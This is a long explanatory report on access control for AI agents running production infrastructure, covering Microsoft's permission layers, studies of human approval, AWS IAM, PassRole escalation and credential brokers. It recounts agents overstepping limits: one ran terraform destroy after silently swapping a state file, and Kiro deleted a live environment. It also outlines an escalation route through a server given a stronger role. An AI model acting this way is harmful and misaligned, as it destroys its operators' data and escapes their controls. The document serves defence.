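- the agent's own identity;
- the context, which includes the incident that prompted the work, the playbook involved and any time limits.

The system permits only what all three parts allow:

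effective access = engineer's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the context allows

The agent does not inherit an engineer's permission to reconfigure routers. It also cannot look up devices that the engineer is not allowed to see, so engineers can't use it as a confused deputy to get around their own restrictions. The log links each action to both the agent and the engineer.

The request then passes through five layers of permission, any of which can refuse it.

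| Layer | What the system checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Membership of a security group | The caller belongs to the required group |
| Tool | Which services the agent may use | It may use the network map but not the service that connects to devices |
| Function | Which operations it may call | It may read a device's details but not update its configuration |
| Parameter | Which values it may supply | A rule rejects any environment whose name begins with "prod" |
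| Execution context | The circumstances of the request | The request must belong to an active incident and cover at most ten devices |

At Microsoft, the team that runs each tool writes the rules for it in a shared repository, where a reviewer must approve every edit. The median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 after the tool teams took over this work from a central team. The engineers acknowledge that this relies on each team knowing enough about security to write correct rules.

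When the agent finds the fault, it asks for a suitable playbook. The playbook runs under a separate identity with permission to write only what its operation requires, and the agent never holds that permission.

Riskier changes need stronger authorization. Reading and diagnosis use ordinary permissions. Configuration changes need elevated access, which lasts at most eight hours and which an agent can use only through a playbook. The highest tier covers production writes that several people must approve one at a time, and agents cannot start these requests. The engineers' reason is that an actor whose behaviour varies should never be able to authorize its own high-risk operations, however good its record. The rule also means that approvers don't have to review many persuasive requests written by a machine.

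Playbooks use reviewers' time well. Microsoft reports 1,474 executions of more than 60 playbooks. Engineers could study each script once, without time pressure, instead of judging a separate proposal for each execution during incidents.

That study covers the steps in the script but not the decision to run it. An agent misled by a planted log entry could request a sound playbook for the wrong router. The parameter rules and the ten-device limit reduce the damage, but the playbook would still run as designed on a healthy router. The engineers say they have not fully solved the related problem of one agent relying on another's output.

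The compound identity also requires the engineer to have an active session. This makes the system harder to use for incidents outside working hours, when an agent that runs around the clock would be most valuable. And playbooks exist only for faults that somebody has anticipated.

### What the eight-month figures measure

Microsoft counted no unauthorized writes by its more than 20 agents over eight months in production. The system blocked all 47 attempts to gain higher privileges that it detected, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. All these figures come from the engineers who designed the system.

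The count of zero unauthorized writes is partly a result of the system's design. The system denies agents every write to the core platform and to network devices, so an unauthorized write there could happen only if the access controls failed. The count is evidence that the controls worked, but it is little evidence of the agents' judgement because it excludes authorized mistakes. If an agent misdiagnosed a fault and a playbook restarted a healthy router, the write would still count as authorized. The paper gives no figure for such cases.

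The 47 attempts reveal more about the agents, although the count can include only those the system detected. The engineers write that agents regularly try to call tools outside their scope because the model wrongly treats those tools as available. These calls can happen without an attacker, and a company that relied only on written instructions to keep agents within scope would have had no other safeguard against them.

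The paper is also inconsistent about what agents may write. One table lists their write access as "read only", but the access matrix permits reading and writing, subject to each tool's own rules, in two categories: telemetry systems, and corporate and DevOps systems (DevOps tools build, test and release software). If the second category includes a code repository or a deployment pipeline, an agent might reach production indirectly, through the privilege amplification that Goel describes.

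The paper also needs to define its operation counts. The abstract mentions thousands of operations a day, but the results table gives 450 agent operations a day. The larger number may include the playbooks' steps. At 450 a day, agents would perform about 108,000 operations in eight months. The paper reports only 3,558 agent messages, so if both figures cover the same period, each message led to about thirty operations. If the 0.3% false denial rate covers all agent operations, the system wrongly refused one or two a day. The paper also reports that agents resolved over 1,400 tasks. This apparently refers to playbook executions, but a script can finish without fixing the fault.

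The division between agents and playbooks is less clear in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a companion to the access-control paper with the same first author. It reports that agents resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human intervention. Its "execution agent" obtains authorization tokens, applies remedies to the infrastructure and adapts when a step partly fails. The agent may do some of this by running playbooks, which both papers describe, but adapting its steps goes beyond starting a fixed script.

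Malik defines five levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent suggests a change and a person executes it, and at level 4 the agent refines its own operating procedures. The system continuously updates its playbooks, using the outcomes of earlier runs and comments from people. A playbook that changes this way remains a reviewed script only if someone reviews each new version. The two papers together don't show that agents without write access can resolve 90% of incidents, because the high resolution rate may depend on execution powers that agents lack in the access-control paper's design.

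### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was present but left execution to an AI agent, and he lost the production database of the DataTalks.Club course platform, which he maintained. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) is his own account of the incident.

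Grigorev was moving another website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev started the deployment and let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build all of it again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources, asked the agent why, and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

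Grigorev wanted to delete only the duplicates, so he told the agent to identify them with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, which contained the missing state file, to his new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the live course platform.

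The agent then reported that it could not complete the deletions and would run `terraform destroy`. It explained that the resources had been created through Terraform, so "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". This is reasonable advice in general, and Grigorev found it logical and did not stop the command. But `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file, and the file now listed production. The command deleted the database and its automated snapshots, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers.

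AWS's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He has since added deletion protection and separate backups. His agents no longer execute Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs every command himself.

Grigorev blames himself for the incident because he had delegated planning, applying and destroying to the agent, which removed the last safety layer. His new rule restores that layer, but it works only if he reads the plans. On the night of the deletion, he was following the agent's output and had already stopped it once, but he let the final command run because the agent's explanation made sense to him.

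The main objection to leaving execution to people is that they approve plans that look plausible. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says that people rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing code altogether. Several studies have since measured how well people review the actions agents ask to take.

### How carefully people review

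Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would approve too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. To measure how carefully users review prompts, researchers have to plant a request that they should refuse.

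Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model classifier judges whether a command is safe in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

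Anthropic published this study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer reviewing a command aimed at her company's order database would presumably take more care. The low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though, because they were the same throughout. Part of that fall may have occurred because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

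Independent studies found higher but still low refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these excess actions. They approved some harmless extras, such as a call to confirm a flight, far more often than other excess actions, but 12 of 34 also let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

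In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests involving email, documents and purchasing. With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the next action, participants approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. These prompts lacked the information that would have shown what was wrong. Tiredness can't explain much of the error rate, since each person made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds.

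Software practitioners report varying care in reviewing agents' permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual review may be less careful than these figures suggest.

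Reviewers who make an effort can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agent work containing defects with no visible symptoms. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. Grigorev similarly followed what the agent was doing but did not check the contents of the state file.

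According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions found that experienced users shift from approving each step towards automatic approval, but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise slow, reversible work, but it is a poor safeguard against a deletion, which may finish before anyone reacts.

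*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not convey what the command would do; some reports involved both. This suggests two remedies: clearer prompts for users who read them, and fewer prompts for users who have stopped.

These studies show that approving individual commands is weak protection. They are less direct evidence against careful review of a pull request, because none of them asked engineers to review a Terraform plan for their own production systems, and an engineer can review a pull request at her own pace and with colleagues.

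### Showing effects instead of commands

The words `terraform destroy` don't show what Terraform will delete. In Grigorev's case, the plan for that command would have listed the production database, the network and the load balancers. A more readable version of the plan could put deletions first, mark which resources hold data, and give the total number affected. A reviewer who expected to remove a few duplicates could then see that the list was wrong, whatever reason the agent gave.

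Hossain and colleagues tested how much presentation matters by dividing volunteers among four interfaces. The two most detailed interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed them in time order, while the other stated the combined effect of the action and linked it to the supporting events.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
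|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from the statement of effects is uncertain: the adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best interface, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the plain prompt.

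The statement also did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. For these, each of the two detailed interfaces led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30. Grigorev's deletion also depended on an earlier step, the replacement of the state file. Terraform has an advantage here because a plan computed just before execution reflects the state file at that point. The reviewer can see that the database is listed for deletion without knowing how it got there.

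For changes to networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that people review a fixed bundle instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains what the change would alter, the conditions it assumes, the checks it has passed, links to the evidence, a plan for trying it on a small part of the system first, and the conditions for reversing it. For the shop, an assumed condition might be "the database rule still allows only internal addresses", which a program can verify just before execution. According to the survey, the bundle doesn't guarantee a good decision.

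More elaborate displays can make people overconfident. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. Its rows of green ticks may have reassured them. A company that changes its approval screen should test whether reviewers catch planted errors, rather than ask them how sure they feel.

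### Fewer prompts

A company can also save people's attention for serious changes by asking them to approve fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The shop might always refuse to open the database port to every address, let an agent fetch metrics without asking, and require an engineer's approval to resize a server. If the sorting is wrong, a dangerous action may go through without anyone seeing it.

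Data from Claude Code gives some support for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. These plans are descriptions of intended work, not Terraform plans, and users may reject them because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. Still, the high rejection rate is evidence that users read the plans.

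Yan found that reducing approval prompts is not enough to stop an agent's excessive actions. One group in that study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as deleting or spending. This cut prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but the share of excessive actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

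The participants may have felt that their rules already protected them, though the study didn't establish this. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show how much an engineer who normally sees hundreds of prompts would benefit from seeing fewer. The result suggests that rules that refuse an action outright protect better than rules that leave the decision until later. For example, a rule that no agent may delete the order database protects the shop better than a prompt asking whether an agent may delete it now.

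Salerno and colleagues add that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise an agent that meets a refusal may try to reach the same end with a different command. Grigorev's agent moved to `terraform destroy` after its earlier deletion method stopped working.

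### A second reviewer

Even when two people must approve each change, they can miss most of the dangerous ones if neither reads closely. Testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two reviewers who each caught that share independently would together catch about 25%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both would read the same plausible explanation.

A model can serve as the second reviewer. It doesn't tire, and a company can control what it reads. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool output because injected instructions would usually arrive there.

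The classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Grigorev's case would have posed the same difficulty because he had asked the agent to delete some resources. A separate program could check the Terraform plan for production databases without having to interpret his consent.

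In the study with testers, the classifier and the inattentive humans together caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A careful engineer who knows the system may help much more, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The second reviewer's reasons can matter more than its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models software patches that looked right but were wrong. In one setting, the smallest of the three models accepted 28 wrong patches, and it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have thought that the task didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong. A process that records only "approved" would discard those warnings. A company could show each named concern to the engineer who decides, or hold the change until someone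 has answered the concern, though this would delay some sound changes.

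## Ordinary access control applied to agents

A company can also let the agent make changes itself, under the access controls that already govern its engineers and programs. On this view, the agent is one more principal, and damage comes from overly broad permissions. A careless engineer or a faulty script could do the same damage with those permissions, so the remedy is to set them properly.

There is a good case for applying ordinary access control to agents, because a permission system refuses a forbidden request whatever led to it. According to AWS, IAM applies the same policies whether a request comes from the web console, the command line or a program. It also contains no language model that injected text could manipulate. If the shop's agent has no permission to open the database port, IAM refuses the request whether it results from a misread metric, a planted log entry or a thief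 using the agent's key. Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that human reviewers are much less reliable.

Companies also have long experience with principals that make mistakes. Engineers type commands into the wrong window, and scripts run against the wrong server. Companies can't predict each error, so they limit what each principal can reach, and they already have the staff, logs and tools to do this. A separate control system for agents would be new software with its own faults, and it would not restrict an engineer whose role allows them to delete production by hand.

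In its security guidance, Microsoft recommends treating every agent as a "first-class principal" with its own managed identity, explicit roles and tightly limited permissions. It warns against relying on prompts, or on the agent doing only what its designers intended, instead of hard limits.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

Amazon defended a similar view after an interruption in December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the report, Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator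 and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

In its published statement, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon says the event affected one service in one of 39 Regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a further reply that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

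Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The Decoder reports that the company had earlier said only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if something went wrong inside Amazon without affecting AWS.

The accounts differ more about the cause than about the events. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's report that the agent had an operator's full permissions is close to Amazon's account of a misconfigured role. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment using permissions it had only because the role was misconfigured.

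Neither account shows what would have happened without the agent. To support its comparison with other tools, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer or a script with the same role was about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon says it has seen no sign that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no figures. The newspaper's anonymous sources don't establish that Kiro's decision was unreasonable given the engineers' request, since rebuilding a broken environment is a normal repair. It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for authorization and received it, or whether the engineer had turned the prompts off. Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Kiro, and according to Engadget its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use among employees.

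Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Its statement could mean that colleagues review only who receives access, or that they review each change. The first would be a correction to permissions, as Amazon's explanation would suggest. The second would add a check that a correctly configured role does not provide.

### Separate identities and limits

In the arrangement the Financial Times described, the agent used the engineer's permissions, so restricting one also restricted the other. Giving each agent its own identity removes that problem and lets the log record which of them acted. Microsoft adds that sharing a secret among several agents makes revocation slow, because cutting off one agent cuts off all of them.

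AWS's guidance for companies that run agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, distinguishes between the agent's identity, the role it uses to call AWS services, the credentials for a single task, and the user it works for. It recommends broad limits on the role and narrower ones on each task. Microsoft's network agents combine several of these four elements in a compound identity.

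The role's own policy gives the agent its permissions. For the shop, it might list reading metrics, resizing servers and editing certain firewall rules.

A permissions boundary is a second policy that limits what a user's or role's own policy can grant, but grants nothing itself. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and servers. When an administrator gives her a policy that allows creating users, she still can't create one because her boundary doesn't include that permission. A boundary is useful for an agent because roles tend to gain permissions over time. If an engineer hurriedly adds permissions to the agent's role during an outage, the boundary still limits them.

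Service control policies, which a company sets across its organisation in AWS Organizations, limit what every user and role in an account can do. They apply even to the root user, the login that comes with each account and otherwise has full access to it.

A session policy narrows one set of temporary credentials. When a program requests credentials for a role from STS, it can include a session policy, and the credentials then grant only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. According to AWS, a session policy cannot add permissions that the role lacks. An agent working on the slow checkout could receive credentials that reach only the checkout servers and expire within an hour. AWS suggests lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for agents.

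Something other than the agent has to request these credentials. If a request includes no session policy, the credentials carry the role's full permissions, so an agent that can assume the role itself can leave the policy out. AWS also limits the text of session policies to 2,048 characters, which a long list of individual resources could exceed.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. They protect much less against an agent's own mistakes, because a request to delete a database takes seconds and can finish before the credential expires.

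### How the layers combine

The simple case is a request in which the principal and the resource belong to the same account and the resource has no access policy of its own. AWS then allows only what every layer allows:

effective permissions = role policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ organisation-wide policy ∩ session policy

It then removes anything that any layer explicitly denies. AWS (2025) distinguishes this explicit denial from an implicit one, which occurs when a policy does not mention an action.

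Suppose the shop's agent is working on the checkout incident. Earlier in the week, an engineer carelessly gave its role permission to create users and delete databases.

| Request | Role policy | Boundary | Organisation-wide policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resize a checkout server | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Resize a warehouse server | Allows | Allows | Allows | No mention | Refused |
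| Create a user | Allows by mistake | No mention | Allows | No mention | Refused |
| Delete the order database | Allows by mistake | Allows | Denies | No mention | Refused |

The mistakes in the role do no harm here because the other layers don't share them. If one person had written all four policies in one sitting, the same mistakes might appear in every layer.

The formula stops working when a resource, such as a storage bucket or secret, has its own policy naming who may use it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, permissions from the resource's policy add to those from the role's policy, so either is normally enough. If the resource's policy names a user or a particular session directly, a boundary does not block the action merely by omitting it. In AWS's example, Nikhil can read a secret whose policy allows him to, even though his boundary doesn't mention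 the secrets store.

An explicit denial in Nikhil's boundary would have stopped him, and organisation-wide limits apply in any case. The shop should explicitly deny anything the agent must never do, such as reading the administrators' secrets, rather than just leave it off the list of allowed actions. Requests between accounts follow different rules.

Policies can also set conditions on the circumstances of a request. AWS suggests limiting agents to approved regions, hours and networks, or to resources that an administrator has labeled with a certain tag. A tag condition depends on controlling who can edit tags. An agent with that permission could get around the condition by tagging the order database as one of its own resources.

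### Attaching a stronger role to a new server

These layers restrict what the agent does under its own role, but an agent may be able to make another principal act for it. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to create servers to add capacity, and to attach any role to them, but has no permission to delete a database. The shop also has a database-admin role, which engineers use for maintenance.

1. The agent creates a server and names database-admin as the server's role.
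2. It includes a start-up script that deletes a database it believes is an unused copy.
3. The server starts and collects temporary credentials for database-admin from the local address that supplies them.
4. The script sends the deletion request. The control plane sees database-admin and allows it.

The agent's boundary and session policy do not apply to the last step because a different principal makes the request. Only the organisation-wide policy, or a restriction on database-admin itself, could still block it.

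AWS describes the same gap with a user called Alice, who isn't allowed to access storage but can give a service a role that is. The remedy is a permission called `iam:PassRole`, which lists the roles that a principal may pass. According to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*, the system checks this permission whenever someone creates a resource with a role or assigns a new role to an existing resource. If the shop lists only the ordinary role for checkout servers, the agent can still add capacity, but its attempt to attach database-admin fails at the first step.

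An asterisk in place of the policy's list of roles lets the agent pass any role in the account, and AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns against it. A company with many roles can sort them into paths, which work like folders, and let the agent pass only the roles in one path. AWS says that tags on the roles are not a reliable way to set this limit. The shop can also edit database-admin's trust policy, which states who may use the role. If the trust policy doesn't include the server service, a new server cannot use the role even when the agent has permission to pass it.

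Google Cloud has an equivalent. Programs there run under service accounts, and attaching a service account to a new server requires permission to act as that account. An administrator can grant this permission for a single service account or for a whole project. A project-wide grant has the same effect as the asterisk in AWS.

Limits on passing roles don't cover roles that are already in place. If a server already runs as database-admin and the agent can log in to it or replace its code, the agent can use that role without passing it. This is the privilege amplification that Goel describes with pipelines, and the company has to prevent it by restricting who can edit whatever runs under a strong role. AWS's activity log has no separate entry for passing a role, so investigators need to look for the evidence in the entry for the server's creation.

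An agent that can create principals poses a similar problem. In another AWS example, an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users only if he attaches a boundary that she wrote and that he cannot edit or remove. When Zhang forgets the boundary, the system refuses to create the user. AWS notes that Zhang can still create a user with access to storage that he lacks, so María is in effect trusting him with that access. The same would be true of an agent in Zhang's place.

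### How common excess permissions are

The case for ordinary access control depends on companies being able to set permissions properly. The evidence suggests that they rarely do, and that some providers' defaults make doing so harder.

*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Agent Engine, the part of Google's Vertex AI platform that runs customers' agents. By default, each agent ran under an identity that Google manages. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested this identity's credentials from the machine's local address. With those credentials, they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download Google's private software images, which an ordinary customer's login could not open. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings in March.

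The credentials' scopes, which limit the Google services a token can reach, were too broad. They included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. But reaching those services also required separate permissions, which the default did not grant.

The demonstration used an agent built to steal credentials, and Palo Alto Networks sells products against such attacks. The bucket permissions that the researchers list allow reading but not changing, although a bucket that holds a Terraform state file may also hold a database password. Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default identity with one of their own. It also told Unit 42 that the default identity could not alter the production images. The repair was ordinary access control, which supports Amazon's side of the argument. But a customer who had accepted the default had not misconfigured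 anything, so the customer was not clearly to blame.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding from Microsoft (2023) that identities in several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the share at 2% and classed half of the permissions as high-risk. The 2024 report draws on customers of Microsoft's own permissions-management product, and Simons (2023), a Microsoft vice-president, promoted the 2023 report alongside that product. Also, an unused permission isn't always excessive. For example, the right to restore a backup may go unused for years and still be necessary.

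The other figure is that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated pipelines, had more privilege than they needed. It comes from a 2022 paper by Koishybayev and colleagues. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) repeats the percentage but describes the 2022 dataset as smaller than its own, so the two later papers differ on how many workflows that dataset covered. In the 2025 study's own sample, 71.2% of workflows left out the block that limits what the pipeline's token may do. Most violations in that study were omissions of this kind, and the most dangerous settings were rare.

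These figures describe people and programs, not AI agents, but agents would inherit the same permissions if a company applied its existing practice unchanged. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

### Elastic least privilege

A fixed role has to cover every task the agent might do, so it is too broad for almost any single task. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent instead keep a small baseline of permissions and borrow others for a limited time. The agent's owner limits what it may borrow, and the security team prohibits certain combinations in any session. One such combination is access to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something, which Podala Narasimha also warns about. The session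 still counts as having these properties after the agent gives a permission back, because what the agent has read remains in its context.

Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time:

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination of properties that the session already has. If the session has one of three properties, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

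The paper's example is a coding agent that must fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline includes public issues, which are untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outward channel, and reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six and returns both permissions, uses 93 units, including a small addition for the repeated request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units.

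Earlier schemes charged people for risky access in a similar way. Parkinson and colleagues add the step of showing the model these prices before it chooses, including the price of permissions it holds but isn't using. A separate service issues the credentials and enforces the limits, so the limits hold even if the model ignores the prices.

In a second example, the agent reads a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth. The ceiling blocks publication both while the agent has this access and after it ends.

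These numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen by the researchers, who say it is not an empirical result. Nobody has yet shown that language models choose the cheaper option, or that they finish their tasks when they do. The researchers propose to test both by comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and also have an enforced budget.

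The budget gives a provable limit. In the example it holds 600 units and refills at five a minute, so in one hour the agent can hold at most 900 weight-minutes of borrowed authority, equivalent to five write permissions for the whole hour, unless the owner approves more. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exposure, not harm, and they would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use. The limit also assumes that the service issues every credential the agent can reach, so a forgotten deployment key on the agent's machine would not be covered.

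### Permitted changes that nobody intended

All these mechanisms check whether an identity may perform an action on a resource, but not whether anyone intended the change. When the shop's agent misdiagnoses a slow query and resizes a checkout server, every layer in the table allows the request, and customers lose their payments. An agent with permission to edit the database's firewall rule can open the port to the world as well as close it. If AWS's engineers sometimes had to rebuild the Cost Explorer environment, even a correctly configured role might have allowed Kiro to delete it.

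Human engineers' roles also allow more than any one task needs, because companies trust engineers' judgement to pick the right action. An agent given the same role gets the same discretion, and the comparison between agents and other principals is weakest here. An ordinary script has no such discretion, and an engineer who misuses it can lose her job. Parkinson and colleagues note that earlier budget schemes worked partly because people feared an audit, which an agent does not.

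The case for ordinary access control is convincing for routine repairs, because narrower roles shrink the difference between what the agent may do and what someone intended. If the agent's credentials allow it only to restart two checkout servers in the next 15 minutes, the worst mistake is a short interruption. The case is weaker where one permission covers both good and bad versions of a change. For example, a role can name the firewall group that the agent may edit, but it often cannot specify which addresses the agent may add.

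Narrow roles also take work to maintain. AWS advises starting with no permissions, adding what each task requires, and reviewing the result every quarter. It offers a tool that drafts policies from the log of what a role has used. That works well for a program that does the same thing every day, but past logs are a poor guide to what an agent will need to handle a new kind of fault.

When a role is too narrow, the agent fails in the middle of an incident and someone widens the role to get the agent working. AWS lists this among its common mistakes. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix what it finds, and grants broader access than intended. Few teams go back to correct this, which is one reason Microsoft wants each agent to have a named owner. The elastic scheme would partly automate the upkeep by proposing to add frequently borrowed permissions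 to the baseline. An owner would still have to decide whether the agent can safely hold a permission permanently, since frequent use shows only that the agent needs it.

A company with five kinds of routine repair can maintain a narrow role for each, but one with hundreds of services will keep having faults that none of its roles cover. Unless it can check each change before it happens, it must either leave those faults to engineers or give the agent a broader role.

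## A separate broker that holds the credentials

A broker allows each change to be checked before it happens, because only the broker holds the credentials to make changes. The agent can propose any repair but has no credential to carry it out. An admission service approves or rejects each proposal, and the broker makes that one change if it is approved.

### Authority for one change at a time

An ordinary role often can't allow good edits to the database's firewall group while blocking harmful ones. A broker can check whether someone approved the exact edit and whether that approval is still valid, so the agent's authority comes from the approved change rather than from its identity.

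The best argument for a separate broker is that an agent can work on many systems without holding power over any of them. An injected instruction can then produce only a bad proposal, and a thief who copies the agent's credentials can only read and propose. Approval can also depend on facts that are hard to encode in a role, such as whether there is an open incident.

Hartman adds in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that agents accumulate access. One agent may hold keys for the cloud, email, a code repository and a ticket system. Each key may grant suitably narrow access, but together they give the agent a blast radius that no ordinary service account was designed to have. Hartman teaches at SANS, a security training organisation, and has submitted a draft design for credential brokers to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

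In Hartman's design, one component decides on requests but cannot reach any credentials, and another issues credentials but acts only on signed decisions. Low-risk requests pass automatically. Moderate-risk requests wait for a person's approval, and destructive or administrative ones also require that person to pass an additional login check. The broker plants fake credentials beside the real ones and revokes everything the agent holds if anyone uses a fake.

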